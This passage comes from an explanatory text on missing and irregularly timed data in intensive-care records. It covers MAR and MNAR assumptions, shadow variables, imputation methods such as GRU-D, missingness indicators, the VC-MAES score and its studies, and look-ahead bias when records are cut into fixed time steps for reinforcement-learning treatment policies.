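This version of MAR is stricter than Rubin's, and the difference matters in a hospital. A doctor who sees a lactate of 5 may order a liver panel, so lactate influences which patients have a bilirubin result, and the data will fail Mohan and Pearl's test. Rubin's definition can still hold, since the high lactate that prompted the order is on record. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an influence is harmless if and only if it stops whenever the value behind it is missing. The lactate example meets this condition because a doctor cannot react to a result that does not exist. But if the doctor orders the liver panel because the patient looks ill, and ill-looking patients have higher lactates, the connection persists even when lactate is missing, and the data are MNAR.

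### Recording the reason for a test

Mathur and colleagues stress that whether MAR holds depends on the chosen set of variables. The same gaps can be MNAR given blood pressure alone but MAR given blood pressure and another variable. They also note that when applied researchers discuss their assumptions at all, they often describe causes, such as a clinician's reasons for ordering a test. The analyst can use those reasons if they are in the record.

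Suppose that in the MNAR unit, 350 of the 400 high-lactate patients and 75 of the 600 normal-lactate patients have mottled skin. Doctors test everyone with mottled skin and 20% of the rest, which produces the 90% and 30% in the example. If nurses had charted the skin, the analyst would have found 425 patients with mottled skin, all with results, and 575 without it, of whom 115 have results (10 high, 105 normal). Each of those 115 gets a weight of 5. The weighted data then contain 350 + 50 = 400 high lactates and 75 + 525 = 600 normal ones, and the mean is 2.90. Without the skin record, the analyst could not have recovered this mean from the data.

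The correction works because doctors tested some patients without mottled skin. If they had tested none, the chart would still show fully why those 575 patients had no result, but it would contain no information about their lactate levels. The condition that every kind of patient has some chance of being measured is called *positivity*. Its failure is a concern in intensive care, where doctors almost never do certain tests on certain patients.

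Charting one reason may also be only a partial fix. If doctors respond to both mottled skin and a family member's remark that the patient seems confused, recording only the skin removes part of the error and brings the data closer to MAR, but does not make them MAR.

Mathur and colleagues show that adding every available variable, which some statisticians have recommended to make MAR more plausible, can have the opposite effect, even when the added variables have no gaps. For example, a patient's total bill for the day rises with severe illness and with every test. Among patients with the same bill, those without a lactate test must have run up the cost some other way, perhaps through more intensive treatment. Within that group, testing and illness would be related even if doctors had ordered the tests by lottery. Mathur and colleagues' result suggests it is safer to use the fully recorded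 variables that causally affect either the values of interest or whether those values are missing. Apart from some special cases, this set achieves MAR if any set of the available variables can. Their analysis of a Stockholm health survey indicated that income should be left out, and including it shrank the estimated effects towards zero.

### Working with data that are missing not at random

If the reason for testing is not in the record, the analyst needs some other source of information. One possibility is a shadow variable, a recorded variable that is related to the missing value but has no further influence on whether that value is missing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, give the two formal conditions for sequences of treatment decisions. For a single missing value *Y*, a candidate *Z* and other recorded data *X*, they become:

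P(tested | *Y*, *Z*, *X*) = P(tested | *Y*, *X*)

P(*Y* | *Z*, *X*, tested) ≠ P(*Y* | *X*, tested)

The equality means that, for patients with the same lactate and the same other data, the chance of being tested does not depend on the shadow variable. The inequality means that the shadow variable and lactate must be dependent among tested patients. Without that dependence, the shadow variable would contain no information about the missing lactates.

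Blood pressure meets both conditions in the MNAR unit, because doctors there ignore it when they decide whom to test. Mohan and Pearl give a method that fits this case. Among tested patients, 80% of those with high lactate have low blood pressure (288 of 360), and so do 30% of those with normal lactate (54 of 180). Since testing depends only on lactate, these percentages also hold for untested patients. The record shows that 50% of the whole unit has low pressure. If *p* is the unknown share with high lactate, then

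0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.5

so *p* is 0.4 and the mean is 2.90. Real lactates take many values instead of two, and a blood pressure recorded only as "low" or "normal" could not separate them all. The analyst would then need a shadow variable with finer gradations, or further assumptions about how testing depends on lactate.

The method works only if doctors ignore blood pressure when deciding whom to test, and most doctors would not. On the MAR record, where they rely on it, the same calculation puts the share of patients with high lactate at −17%. That answer is impossible, so the mistake is easy to see, but a smaller violation may go unnoticed. Suppose doctors still test 90% of high-lactate patients, but among patients with normal lactate they test 40% of those with low pressure and 25% of those with normal pressure. The method then gives a mean lactate of 2.33, which looks reasonable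 but is wrong by 0.57.

Finding a convincing shadow variable in intensive care is therefore difficult. For records that end early because the patient left the unit, Wang and colleagues used the patient's previous score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The earlier score is related to the later one, but it may well also influence discharge directly, because a doctor may want to see two good scores in a row before discharging someone.

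In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst tries a range of assumptions about the missing values and reports how the answer changes. In the MNAR unit, weighting by blood pressure amounts to assuming that untested patients have the same average lactate as tested patients with the same blood pressure. If the untested patients' average is lower than this by *δ*, the estimated mean for the unit is 3.61 − 0.46*δ*, because 46% of the patients have no result. The estimate is 3.38 for a *δ* of 0.5, 3.15 for a *δ* of 1 and 2.92 for a *δ* of 1.5. The analyst cannot tell from the record which *δ* is right, but intensive-care doctors may have a fair idea of how much lower lactate tends to be in the patients they don't test.

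The assumption can also be stated as the probability that a reading is missing, given its value. A textbook section, *3.8 Nonignorable missing data*, works through the conversion for systolic blood pressure. In its example, 12.2% of readings are missing, and a reading of 100 makes up 1.5% of the recorded values and 5.8% of the missing ones, so 35% of the readings of 100 are missing. Some doctors may find it easier to estimate how often they would skip a test at a given lactate level than to guess the average level among patients they never tested.

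An analyst who does not want to assume anything about the untested patients can report bounds. If the 460 patients without a result all had a lactate of 1.5, the mean would be 2.76, and if they all had 5, it would be 4.37. The true mean must lie between these figures. Statisticians call this *partial identification*, because the data narrow the answer to a range, not a single number. Each defensible assumption narrows it further. If doctors agree that untested patients have, on average, no higher lactates than tested patients with the same blood pressure, the upper limit drops to 3.61. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

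Bounds can be too wide to be useful. The example uses lactates of 1.5 and 5 for convenience. If an untested patient's lactate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 20, the bounds would be 2.30 and 11.27, which would help with few clinical decisions.

Mohan and Pearl mention a more direct remedy, following up a random sample of the people with missing values. A unit could draw blood from, say, 46 of the 460 untested patients and use their results to estimate the average for the rest. This is possible in a new study, but not for patients who left a Boston hospital in 2008.

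### Prediction and treatment effects

How much MNAR matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose, in the same example, that 40% of high-lactate patients die and 10% of the others do. The 460 untested patients in the MNAR unit include 40 with high lactate and 420 with normal lactate, so 58 of them die, or 12.6%. A model that predicts a 12.6% risk for a patient without a lactate result is correct on average. It can do this without the missing lactate values because it predicts from the record as it is, including its gaps. Johnson and colleagues observed that even filling every gap with the variable's average, a very crude method, does not appear to make critical care prediction systems much worse.

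The prediction is accurate only while doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. If a shortage of test kits stopped all testing, the patients without a result would be the entire unit, and 22% of them would die, but the model would still predict 12.6%.

Estimating the effect of a treatment is harder than prediction, even if habits never change. Suppose that a vasopressor has no effect on survival. Among the 460 untested patients, doctors give it to 30 of the 40 with high lactate and 42 of the 420 with normal lactate, because of things they notice but do not chart. About 16 of the 72 treated patients die (22.5%), compared with about 42 of the 388 untreated patients (10.8%), so the drug seems to double the risk of death. If everyone's lactate were on record, an analyst could compare patients with the same level and would find no difference. Both percentages are accurate as predictions,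 but taking them as a reason to withhold the drug would be a mistake.

*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) explains that researchers often treat causal inference as a missing-data problem because even a complete record lacks the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive. An analyst therefore has to account for how doctors chose treatments as well as tests. Mohan and Pearl state this requirement formally. If an analyst could not determine a treatment's effect from complete data, they cannot determine it when some values are missing.

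Some questions can still be answered from MNAR data. Mohan and Pearl describe a study in which patients receive two treatments in succession and some drop out because of side effects. The data are MNAR because patients who have side effects are less likely to report them. The effect of the two treatments on the outcome is still recoverable because the treatments did not depend on the patients' health and, given the treatments and the earlier outcome, dropping out is unrelated to the later outcome. In intensive care, however, doctors choose treatments, and often tests, based on the patient's condition.

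## Filling the gaps and telling the model where they were

Most programs that learn treatment policies need a number for every variable at every step, so analysts must fill the gaps. Any way of filling them involves a guess about why the values are missing. Analysts can also add inputs that show which values were filled in and how long ago each variable was last measured. This often improves predictions, but part of the improvement comes from clinicians' judgement about what to measure and when, and clinicians are the people who would use the policy for advice.

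### Filling one patient's lactate record

In an invented example, a patient with sepsis has a lactate of 4.6 mmol/L at midnight and 3.8 at 6 am. Nobody orders another test that day, but the program needs values for noon and 6 pm. A normal lactate is 1.2, and the average of all lactate results in the database is 2.4.

Carrying the last value forward puts 3.8 in both gaps. This assumes the level has not changed since the last test, on the reasoning that clinicians repeat a test when they expect an important change. That assumption looks doubtful for this patient, since lactate was already falling when testing stopped. The method also needs a backup for variables that nobody has measured yet.

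An analyst who fills gaps with a normal value would enter 1.2 for a missing lactate result, assuming that staff skipped the test because they expected a normal result. That guess is sensible for a patient who has never had a lactate test, but poor after a result of 3.8 or once a patient is receiving only comfort care.

Filling with the mean gives 2.4. This treats untested patients as typical of tested ones, which is reasonable if the data are MCAR. In the MNAR unit described earlier, where doctors tested mostly patients with high lactate, the tested patients averaged 3.83 and the untested ones 1.80. Filling with the tested patients' mean would have made the untested patients look far sicker than they were.

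Multiple imputation fills each gap several times. A statistical model predicts lactate from the other recorded data, such as blood pressure and earlier lactates, and draws a plausible value at random for each copy of the dataset. Five copies might contain 1.9, 2.1, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 for this patient at 6 pm. The analyst runs the same analysis on every copy and averages the results. With *m* copies, the uncertainty of the averaged estimate is

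total variance = average variance within copies + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between copies

The second term grows when the copies differ more, so the result reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. The usual versions assume MAR, because they estimate missing lactate values from patients who were tested. A common version, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), handles many incomplete variables by predicting each from the others in turn. The copies are awkward for a treatment policy because they can lead to different actions. A policy that starts a vasopressor when lactate is above 2 would do so in four of the five copies but not in the fifth.

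None of these methods marks the 6 pm value as a guess. A missingness indicator does, and adding the time since the last measurement shows how old the information is. With carrying forward, the noon entry becomes "3.8, filled in, 6 hours" and the 6 pm entry becomes "3.8, filled in, 12 hours". The program can then learn from past patients what such a gap tends to mean, even if the analyst doesn't know why anyone skipped the test. This approach assumes that a gap will mean the same thing for the next patient.

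Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, built this information into the filling itself. Their model, GRU-D, is based on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that reads a record step by step and keeps a running summary of it. GRU-D starts from the last recorded value and moves it towards the mean as the gap gets longer:

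*x*used = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · [*γ* · *x*last + (1 − *γ*) · *x*mean]

*γ* = exp(−max(0, *wδ* + *b*))

Here *m* is 1 if staff measured the variable at that step and 0 if they did not, and *δ* is the time since the last measurement. The decay factor *γ* is unrelated to the discount factor in the Bellman equation. The network learns *w* and *b* for each variable. If *w* is 0.1 per hour and *b* is 0 for lactate, then *γ* is 0.55 at noon and 0.30 at 6 pm, and the filled values are 3.17 and 2.82. If *w* and *b* are both 0, the formula carries the last value forward, and if *w* is very large, the filled value reaches the mean almost at once. GRU-D applies a similar decay to its running summary and also receives *m* directly as an input.

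Che and colleagues justify the drift towards the mean partly on the grounds that the body tends to return to its normal state. But if doctors mostly test sick patients, the mean of the recorded results is not a normal value. With the same *w*, a patient whose last lactate was a healthy 1.2 would have it filled in as 2.04 after twelve hours, just above the level that counts as a sign of septic shock. The network can learn to allow for this because its input marks which values were filled in.

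| Method | Lactate used at 6 pm | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying forward | 3.8 | The level has not changed since the last test |
| Normal value | 1.2 | Staff expected a normal result |
| Mean | 2.4 | Untested patients resemble tested ones |
| Multiple imputation | Several draws, such as 1.9 to 3.4 | The recorded data account for who had a test |
| Carrying forward with indicator and time | 3.8, filled in, 12 hours | Gaps mean the same for new patients as for past ones |
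| GRU-D | 2.82, filled in, 12 hours | As above, and old values drift towards the mean |

### Simple and statistical filling in prediction

Statisticians generally prefer multiple imputation for estimating effects, but it has often done poorly in prediction. Che and colleagues predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 19,714 MIMIC-III admissions, in which over 80% of values were missing. An ordinary GRU had an AUROC of 0.825 with mean filling, 0.819 with the last value carried forward and 0.753 with MICE, a form of multiple imputation. However, their version of MICE treated each time step as a separate case, so it could not use a patient's earlier readings.

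Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, gave statistical imputation a better chance by including values from the two previous four-hour periods. They studied 886 children on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive-care unit. They constructed a complete dataset, then deleted values under MCAR, MAR and three strengths of MNAR so that they could compare each filled value with the one removed. Carrying the last value forward had the smallest errors and generally gave the best predictions of blood pressure four hours later and of whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully. Multiple imputation with random forests, which average many decision trees, was sometimes as good or slightly better. The amount of missing data affected accuracy more than the mechanism did.

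The design somewhat favoured carrying forward. To complete the dataset, Digitale and colleagues had mostly drawn straight lines between recorded values or copied the nearest one, which makes a patient look steadier than they may have been. Carrying forward still had the smallest errors when the team checked only values that staff had recorded. Testing several missingness mechanisms is also a strength, since many comparisons rely on an unrealistic one. In *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 46 studies of missing-data methods for health records and found that 29 simulated data missing completely at random (MCAR).

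Mean filling had the largest errors in the San Francisco study, but it worked fairly well when the prediction model used decision trees. Digitale and colleagues suggest that a constant fill creates a pattern the model can use. If every missing lactate is filled in as exactly 2.4, a tree can separate the patients with that value from everyone else, so the constant in effect marks the value as missing. A linear model cannot single out one value this way, and mean filling did worse with linear models.

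### The VC-MAES early-warning score

Filling gaps with normal values can preserve the same kind of information. VC-MAES, a commercial score from the South Korean company AITRICS, estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. It replaces a missing result with the patient's last one, or with a normal value if there is no earlier result. Sim, Hahn and colleagues tested it in *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) on 6,039 cases at a hospital in Daegu, 217 of which involved one of these events.

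VC-MAES had an AUROC of 0.918 with its usual method of filling in missing results. This fell to 0.827 with MICE, and to 0.883 when the team used random values from around the mean. The team calculated the means separately for patients who did and did not deteriorate, which no hospital could do in advance. This should have made the prediction easier, but the AUROC still fell.

Most of the loss in performance came from false alarms. Among patients who stayed well, 83% had no lactate result, compared with 7% of those who deteriorated. Filling the gaps with results typical of patients whom doctors had chosen to test raised the average risk score of those who stayed well from 7.7 to 10.6, but barely changed the average for those who deteriorated. At the threshold that detected 80% of events, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%.

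The comparison is uneven because Sim and colleagues changed how gaps were filled in a finished model that AITRICS had designed to work with normal values. A model trained on data filled in by MICE might have done better with MICE. Obstetrics and gynaecology supplied 64% of the cases but only 10 of the 217 events, so part of the high AUROC probably reflects how easily a model can tell these patients from much sicker ones in internal medicine. Six of the 13 authors worked for AITRICS.

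The team tested the ordering pattern more directly with two new models of the same design. One used only age and five vital signs and had an AUROC of 0.831. The other also used a yes/no variable for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, and had an AUROC of 0.849. The orders therefore added some information that the vital signs lacked, although they may also have helped identify the department.

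A follow-up study at another South Korean hospital makes a larger claim in its title, *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*. Sim, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied VC-MAES to 24,359 admissions. Its AUROC was 0.86 for patients with many chronic diseases and 0.85 for the rest, although the second group was missing nearly twice as many sodium results (27% against 14%). They attribute the similar performance to the information in the pattern of testing. But VC-MAES had reached an AUROC of 0.896 in Daegu using only vital signs and age, so the amount of laboratory data may not matter much to this score. Testing a version without access to the testing pattern would have helped to show which explanation is right.

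### Indicators across outcomes and hospitals

How much missingness indicators help depends on what the model is predicting. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) used 48,336 intensive-care records to train the same kind of network with and without indicators. For sepsis, they trained on records from one hospital system and tested on records from another.

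| Prediction | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any time, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The largest gain was for length of stay, which depends on hospital routine as well as illness. For deaths, the indicators helped in every age group over 55 but gave mixed results in younger patients, and they made no difference in the coronary care unit.

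The two sepsis results are the most relevant to treatment. In the whole-record task, the network received all the data up to the end of the stay, including tests doctors had ordered after they began to suspect sepsis. Some of the gain may therefore have come from detecting a diagnosis that doctors had already made. The hourly task used only the data available at each hour, as a bedside system must. In that task, the indicators led to earlier detection but more false alarms and a slightly lower AUROC. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is stronger evidence that the indicators did not help than that they did harm.

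Che and colleagues found a similar dependence in an artificial test. They deleted values from complete recordings of hand gestures in four ways, each more closely related to the type of gesture than the last. A network with plain indicators did well when the gaps were informative and badly when they were not, while GRU-D did well in all four settings. In predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, GRU-D scored 0.853, compared with 0.838 for a GRU that received the indicators and times as extra inputs. That GRU scored 0.837 with only the indicators and 0.827 with only the times. The differences are small, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from knowing which measurements staff had taken, and much less from knowing how old the others were.

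### Indicators in a heparin policy

Prediction accuracy does not establish that indicators lead to better treatment. Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, appear to have been the first to test whether they do. They noted that reinforcement learning researchers commonly carried values forward without marking them, as the AI Clinician's developers had done.

Their data came from 8,983 intensive-care patients at Stanford who received heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, so doctors adjust the dose to keep a measure of clotting time between 40 and 80 seconds. They often also order other tests, such as bilirubin, because liver problems can disturb both clotting and how the body processes heparin.

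Fleming and colleagues compared the clotting times just before and just after each set of tests. The median change was 27.1 seconds when the set did not include prothrombin time, another clotting test, and 35.4 seconds when it did. For bilirubin, the median change was 32.7 seconds without the test and 36.2 with it. Differences in the same direction were statistically significant for six companion tests, although two of them, prothrombin time and the international normalized ratio, gave identical figures. Missing tests therefore indicated a steadier patient, but clotting times still varied considerably, since even 27 seconds is two thirds of the width of the target range.

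The team then learned heparin policies with and without indicators. A policy lost 1 point at each step, to discourage long stays, and lost more for clotting times outside the target range. The team estimated the policies' values with four versions of importance sampling, which gives past patients more weight if the policy would probably have chosen the doses they received. Less negative values are better.

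| Estimator | No indicators | Indicators in evaluation only | Indicators in policy and evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | −0.547 | −0.538 | −0.504 |
| Standard, weighted | −2.159 | −2.155 | −2.049 |
| Stepwise | −1.137 | −1.118 | −1.046 |
| Stepwise, weighted | −3.843 | −3.838 | −3.710 |

Indicators improved the estimate in every row, but none of the improvements was significant. The agreement between rows is weaker support than four independent results would be, because all four estimators use the same patients and policies. The estimates are also hard to believe. Every step subtracts at least 1 point, so no policy can have a true value of −0.5. Estimates for the same policy also differ by a factor of seven, so an improvement of a few hundredths or a tenth of a point is difficult to interpret. The study gives good reason to expect that indicators would help a heparin policy,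 but very little evidence that they did.

### Missingness and text in OPL-MT-MNAR

Liang and colleagues report a much larger improvement for sepsis. Their system, OPL-MT-MNAR, extends GRU-D with counts of past measurements, the share of values missing so far and the frequency of measurement over the previous six hours. It also uses clinical notes and the times when staff wrote them. A further component estimates how earlier treatments have affected the patient.

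The team judged policies by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), an off-policy evaluation method that fits a model of a policy's expected future reward. On MIMIC-III, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, OPL-MT-MNAR scored 0.679 and the clinicians 0.528. The policies from networks that used mean filling (0.483), carrying forward (0.488) or ordinary GRU-D (0.508) all scored below the clinicians, though GRU-D again did better than simple filling.

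Much of the advantage depended on the notes. Without any text, OPL-MT-MNAR scored 0.574. Radiology and microbiology reports raised this to 0.596, nursing notes alone to 0.624, and all the text together to 0.679. The advantage over the clinicians was 0.151 with all the text and 0.046 without any. Yet when Liang and colleagues kept the text and removed all the missingness features, the score dropped to 0.548, lower than the score without text.

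The two contributions overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain. A plain version of the system, without the missingness features, scored 0.507. If this stands for a model with neither missingness features nor text, which may be only roughly right, the four scores are:

| | No text | With text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missingness features | 0.507 | 0.548 |
| With missingness features | 0.574 | 0.679 |

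On these figures, the missingness features add 0.067 without text and 0.131 with it, while text adds 0.041 without the missingness features and 0.105 with them, so each appears to add more when the other is present. One likely reason is that notes fill gaps in the measurements. Nursing notes raised the score by 4% when the last measurement was no more than an hour old and by 21% when it was more than four hours old. If the program's inputs show that a lactate value is old, there is more reason to rely on a recent note. The timing of the notes mattered far less, since removing that information lowered the full score only to 0.665.

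The other databases show the effect of the missingness features more clearly because text played a smaller part. On eICU, which has no notes, the system scored 0.604 and the clinicians 0.534. On MIMIC-IV, it scored 0.606 without text and 0.634 with it, compared with 0.521 for the clinicians. These results suggest that the system can outscore clinicians using only measurements and their timing, though by about half the headline figure. They do not isolate the effect of the missingness features, because the system also differs from its competitors in other ways.

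All of these scores are estimates from past records, and the clinicians' score offers a rough check on them. In the MIMIC-III group, 13.2% of patients died, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 18 steps, the clinicians' average return should be about 0.60 or higher, unless deaths were much more common among the test patients. The FQE estimate was 0.528. An error of 0.07 would be nearly half the policy's advantage. The reported confidence interval for the clinicians, 0.520 to 0.536, does not include 0.60, probably because it reflects variation between patients but not faults in the fitted model.

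A policy can also score well while recommending questionable treatment. Liang and colleagues counted violations of sepsis guidelines, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids. The rate was 7.9% for the clinicians and 13.1% for the OPL-MT-MNAR policy, although the policy scored higher. When the team added a penalty for violations, the policy's rate fell to 5.3% and its score fell only to 0.662. Liang and colleagues describe their results as observational evidence, not proof of clinical benefit. Researchers can use the scores to help decide which policies deserve further study, but not to establish that more patients would have survived.

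### Should a policy know which tests doctors ordered?

One argument for indicators is that, without them, a model may treat a twelve-hour-old lactate as a new result. Leaving them out also does not reliably hide the clinicians' behaviour, since a flexible model can often recognise a constant fill or an exactly repeated value. An explicit indicator at least lets the analyst see what the model is using.

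There is also evidence that clinicians' concern is worth passing on to the model. In the second VC-MAES paper, Sim and colleagues describe a study in which breathing rates that staff recorded by hand predicted deterioration better than rates from an automatic device, perhaps because the entries reflected how worried the staff were. They also describe a randomised trial in which CONCERN, a warning system based on patterns in nurses' documentation, reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. The trial is stronger evidence than any retrospective score because it measured what happened to patients when the system was used.

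CONCERN, however, alerts the team to a nurse's worry. A treatment policy that uses a doctor's test orders may base its advice to that doctor on the doctor's own worry. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient is going into shock and orders a lactate test. Before the result arrives, a program that had put the risk at 10% raises it to 30%, purely because of the order. If the doctor treats this rise as independent evidence and adds it to the original estimate, the chance becomes 62%. The doctor might then start a vasopressor, although neither the doctor nor the program has learned anything new about the patient.

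The same dependence can carry doctors' unfair or careless habits into the model's advice. If doctors test one group of patients less than others who are equally ill, a model may learn that a missing test in this group means good health. Singh and colleagues warn that models that use missingness as a feature could spread existing biases in care. Digitale and colleagues left missingness indicators out of their models because critics consider such indicators unreliable when hospitals change their practices.

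A compromise is to tell the policy how old each measurement is but not that someone has just ordered a new one. A twelve-hour-old lactate is a poor guide to the patient's present state, whatever the reason for the delay. Clinicians would still influence what the policy sees, since they also decide how long to wait between tests, and the MIMIC-III results of Che and colleagues suggest that this compromise would lose much of the gain in prediction.

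Analysts can also use indicators to evaluate a policy that doesn't receive them as inputs. Doctors who are worried about a patient tend to order more tests and treat more aggressively, so an evaluation that accounts for the tests can correct for some of the severity that nobody charted. For example, the middle column of Fleming and colleagues' results shows a policy without indicators, evaluated with them. It scored slightly lower than the policy with indicators on all four estimators, but the differences were smaller than the variation in the estimates across parts of the data.

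## Cutting irregular records into fixed time steps

Dividing a record into fixed time steps creates many of the gaps that analysts later have to fill. Staff measure lactate when they see a reason to, rather than every four hours. When an analyst divides a three-day stay into eighteen four-hour steps, every step without a lactate result becomes a missing value, even if staff did every test they had planned.

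Analysts divide a hospital stay into fixed time steps because most learning algorithms require it. The usual form of the Bellman equation assumes a *Markov decision process* with one state, one action and one reward per step, and equal time between steps. Analysts average or sum the data within each step to turn an irregular record into a regular table. The AI Clinician used four-hour steps, and Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, note that nearly all later work on sepsis did the same.

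In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. In 43 of them, the researchers resampled the data into regular time steps. Of the other seven, three used data that were already regular, three treated unevenly spaced visits as evenly spaced, and only one modelled the uneven timing. Most of the 50 studies were unlikely to reveal any harm from how they handled timing, because 45 evaluated their policies only on past records. Two used a simulator, and three tested a policy on patients.

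### How steps create gaps and hide events

If staff do a blood test once a day and the analyst uses four-hour steps, five of every six steps have no result, so 83% of the values are missing. The same testing gives 96% missing with one-hour steps and none with one-day steps. A published rate of missing data therefore depends on the analyst's choice of step as well as on what the staff did. If the analyst fills the four-hour gaps by carrying the last result forward, five of every six values that the program learns from are copies.

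Steps can also hide measurements that staff did take. Jeter and colleagues point out that vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on the drug within a single four-hour step. Suppose the hourly readings of mean arterial pressure are 78, 52, 70 and 80 mmHg. Their average is 70, above the usual target of 65. The table then shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor, and a program could learn from many such rows that normal pressure calls for one. For this reason, Jeter and colleagues used one-hour steps when they re-created the AI Clinician, so they did not test exactly the original design.

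Averaging also removes signs of a doctor's concern. A worried doctor might order lactate tests at 12:30, 1:30 and 3 pm and get results of 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3 mmol/L. The average for the time step is 3.1, the same as for a single routine test with that result. The average doesn't show the rise or that someone ordered three tests in under three hours. An analyst can preserve some of this information by adding the number of tests and the latest value to the table.

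This loss of detail can bias what the program learns. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, describe the bias as a form of confounding. In the blood-pressure example, the doctor reacted to a reading of 52, but the table contains only the average of 70. Among patients with an average of 70, those who received a vasopressor had probably been sicker than those who did not, and the program has no variable that separates them. The program may attribute to the drug deaths that the earlier collapse caused. *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment* (2023) concludes more generally that methods based on fixed steps can seldom avoid some bias unless the analyst makes strict assumptions about what happens between steps.

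### A glucose spike and an insulin change in the same step

The order of events within a step causes a separate problem. Suppose a patient is receiving 2 units of insulin an hour, and the analyst uses steps that start at 8 am, noon and 4 pm.

- At 9 and 11 am, the patient's glucose is 7.0 and 7.4 mmol/L, which is normal for intensive care.
- At 12:30 pm it is 14.0, and at 12:44 the nurse raises the insulin to 5 units an hour.
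- At 2 pm it is 11.0, and at 3:30 it is 8.0.
- At 4 pm the nurse returns the insulin to 2 units, and at 6 pm glucose is 7.0.

The average glucose is 7.2 in the morning step, 11.0 in the afternoon step and 7.0 in the evening step. The average insulin rate in the afternoon step is about 4.5 units an hour. The analyst has to decide which glucose value to pair with that insulin rate.

| Pairing | Glucose before treatment | Insulin | Glucose after treatment |
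| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same step | 11.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Treatment shifted by one step | 7.2 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| Step ends when treatment changes | 14.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |

In the same-step pairing, two of the three readings in the average of 11.0 came after the nurse had raised the insulin, so the "before" value already includes some of the drug's effect. Researchers call this look-ahead. The pairing still looks sensible because insulin follows high glucose and glucose then falls. At the bedside, however, the program cannot calculate the afternoon average until 4 pm. It would then recommend 4.5 units an hour for the evening, when the patient's glucose is already 8.0 and falling, and that dose could push the glucose dangerously low.

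Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in sepsis research in *Off by a beat*. Frost and colleagues cite their work for the warning that measurements from after the start of a treatment may already reflect its effects, so an analyst should not summarise both over the same step. The recommended remedy is to shift the actions by one step, so that each state goes with the treatment in the following step. Sun and Tang use this arrangement. If step *k* runs from time *t*ₖ to *t*ₖ₊₁, then

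state *s*ₖ uses records up to *t*ₖ₊₁, and action *a*ₖ is the treatment between *t*ₖ₊₁ and *t*ₖ₊₂

After the shift, no state can contain a measurement that staff took after the treatment began, which is the right rule for a program that has to give advice in real time. In the example, though, the shift makes it look as if a nurse more than doubled the insulin of a patient with a normal glucose of 7.2, and the glucose then rose to 11.0. The reading of 14.0 that prompted the change now looks like a result of it.

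In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) avoided both errors by ending a one-hour step early if a treatment fell inside it and moving any later measurements into the next step. In the example, the state would then contain the 14.0 and neither of the later readings. They say this approach is rare in reinforcement learning. The method depends on accurate treatment times, and with a four-hour window the 14.0 would still be averaged with the two normal morning readings.

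The problem also arises outside reinforcement learning. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026), which is about using past records to imitate a clinical trial, explains that an analyst who divides follow-up into intervals must also assume whether treatment or outcome comes first in each one. One established method can give biased estimates if treatment comes first.

Frost and colleagues measured how often the shifted pairing reverses events in real records. Among 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients receiving continuous insulin, they found 39,342 cases in which clinicians increased insulin after a glucose above 10.0 mmol/L and 2,049 in which they reduced or stopped it after a glucose below 3.9 mmol/L. The median delay was 14 minutes for high glucose and 8 minutes for low. In more than 70% of cases, the glucose reading and the insulin change fell within a single step, and this share grew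 with the length of the step.

This is mostly because two events 14 minutes apart have about a 77% chance of falling within the same one-hour step, and about a 94% chance with four-hour steps. Shifting can preserve the order reliably only if steps are much shorter than the time staff take to react, and steps in published work are rarely that short.

However, the 70% figure probably overstates the number of misleading pairs, because it counts every pair within one step as reversed. If the patient's glucose had already averaged 12 in the previous step, the shifted record would still show high glucose followed by more insulin, which is roughly what happened. The reversal is most harmful when the change is sudden, as in the example, which is when a patient most needs the right dose.

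### A simulated trial of resampled data

Frost and colleagues used simulated patients to test whether such distortions lead to worse treatment, because trying a bad policy on real patients would be unsafe. Their 30 virtual patients came from the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They used 18 for training, six for choosing settings and six for the final test. Glucose readings were available every ten minutes, but each insulin decision stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

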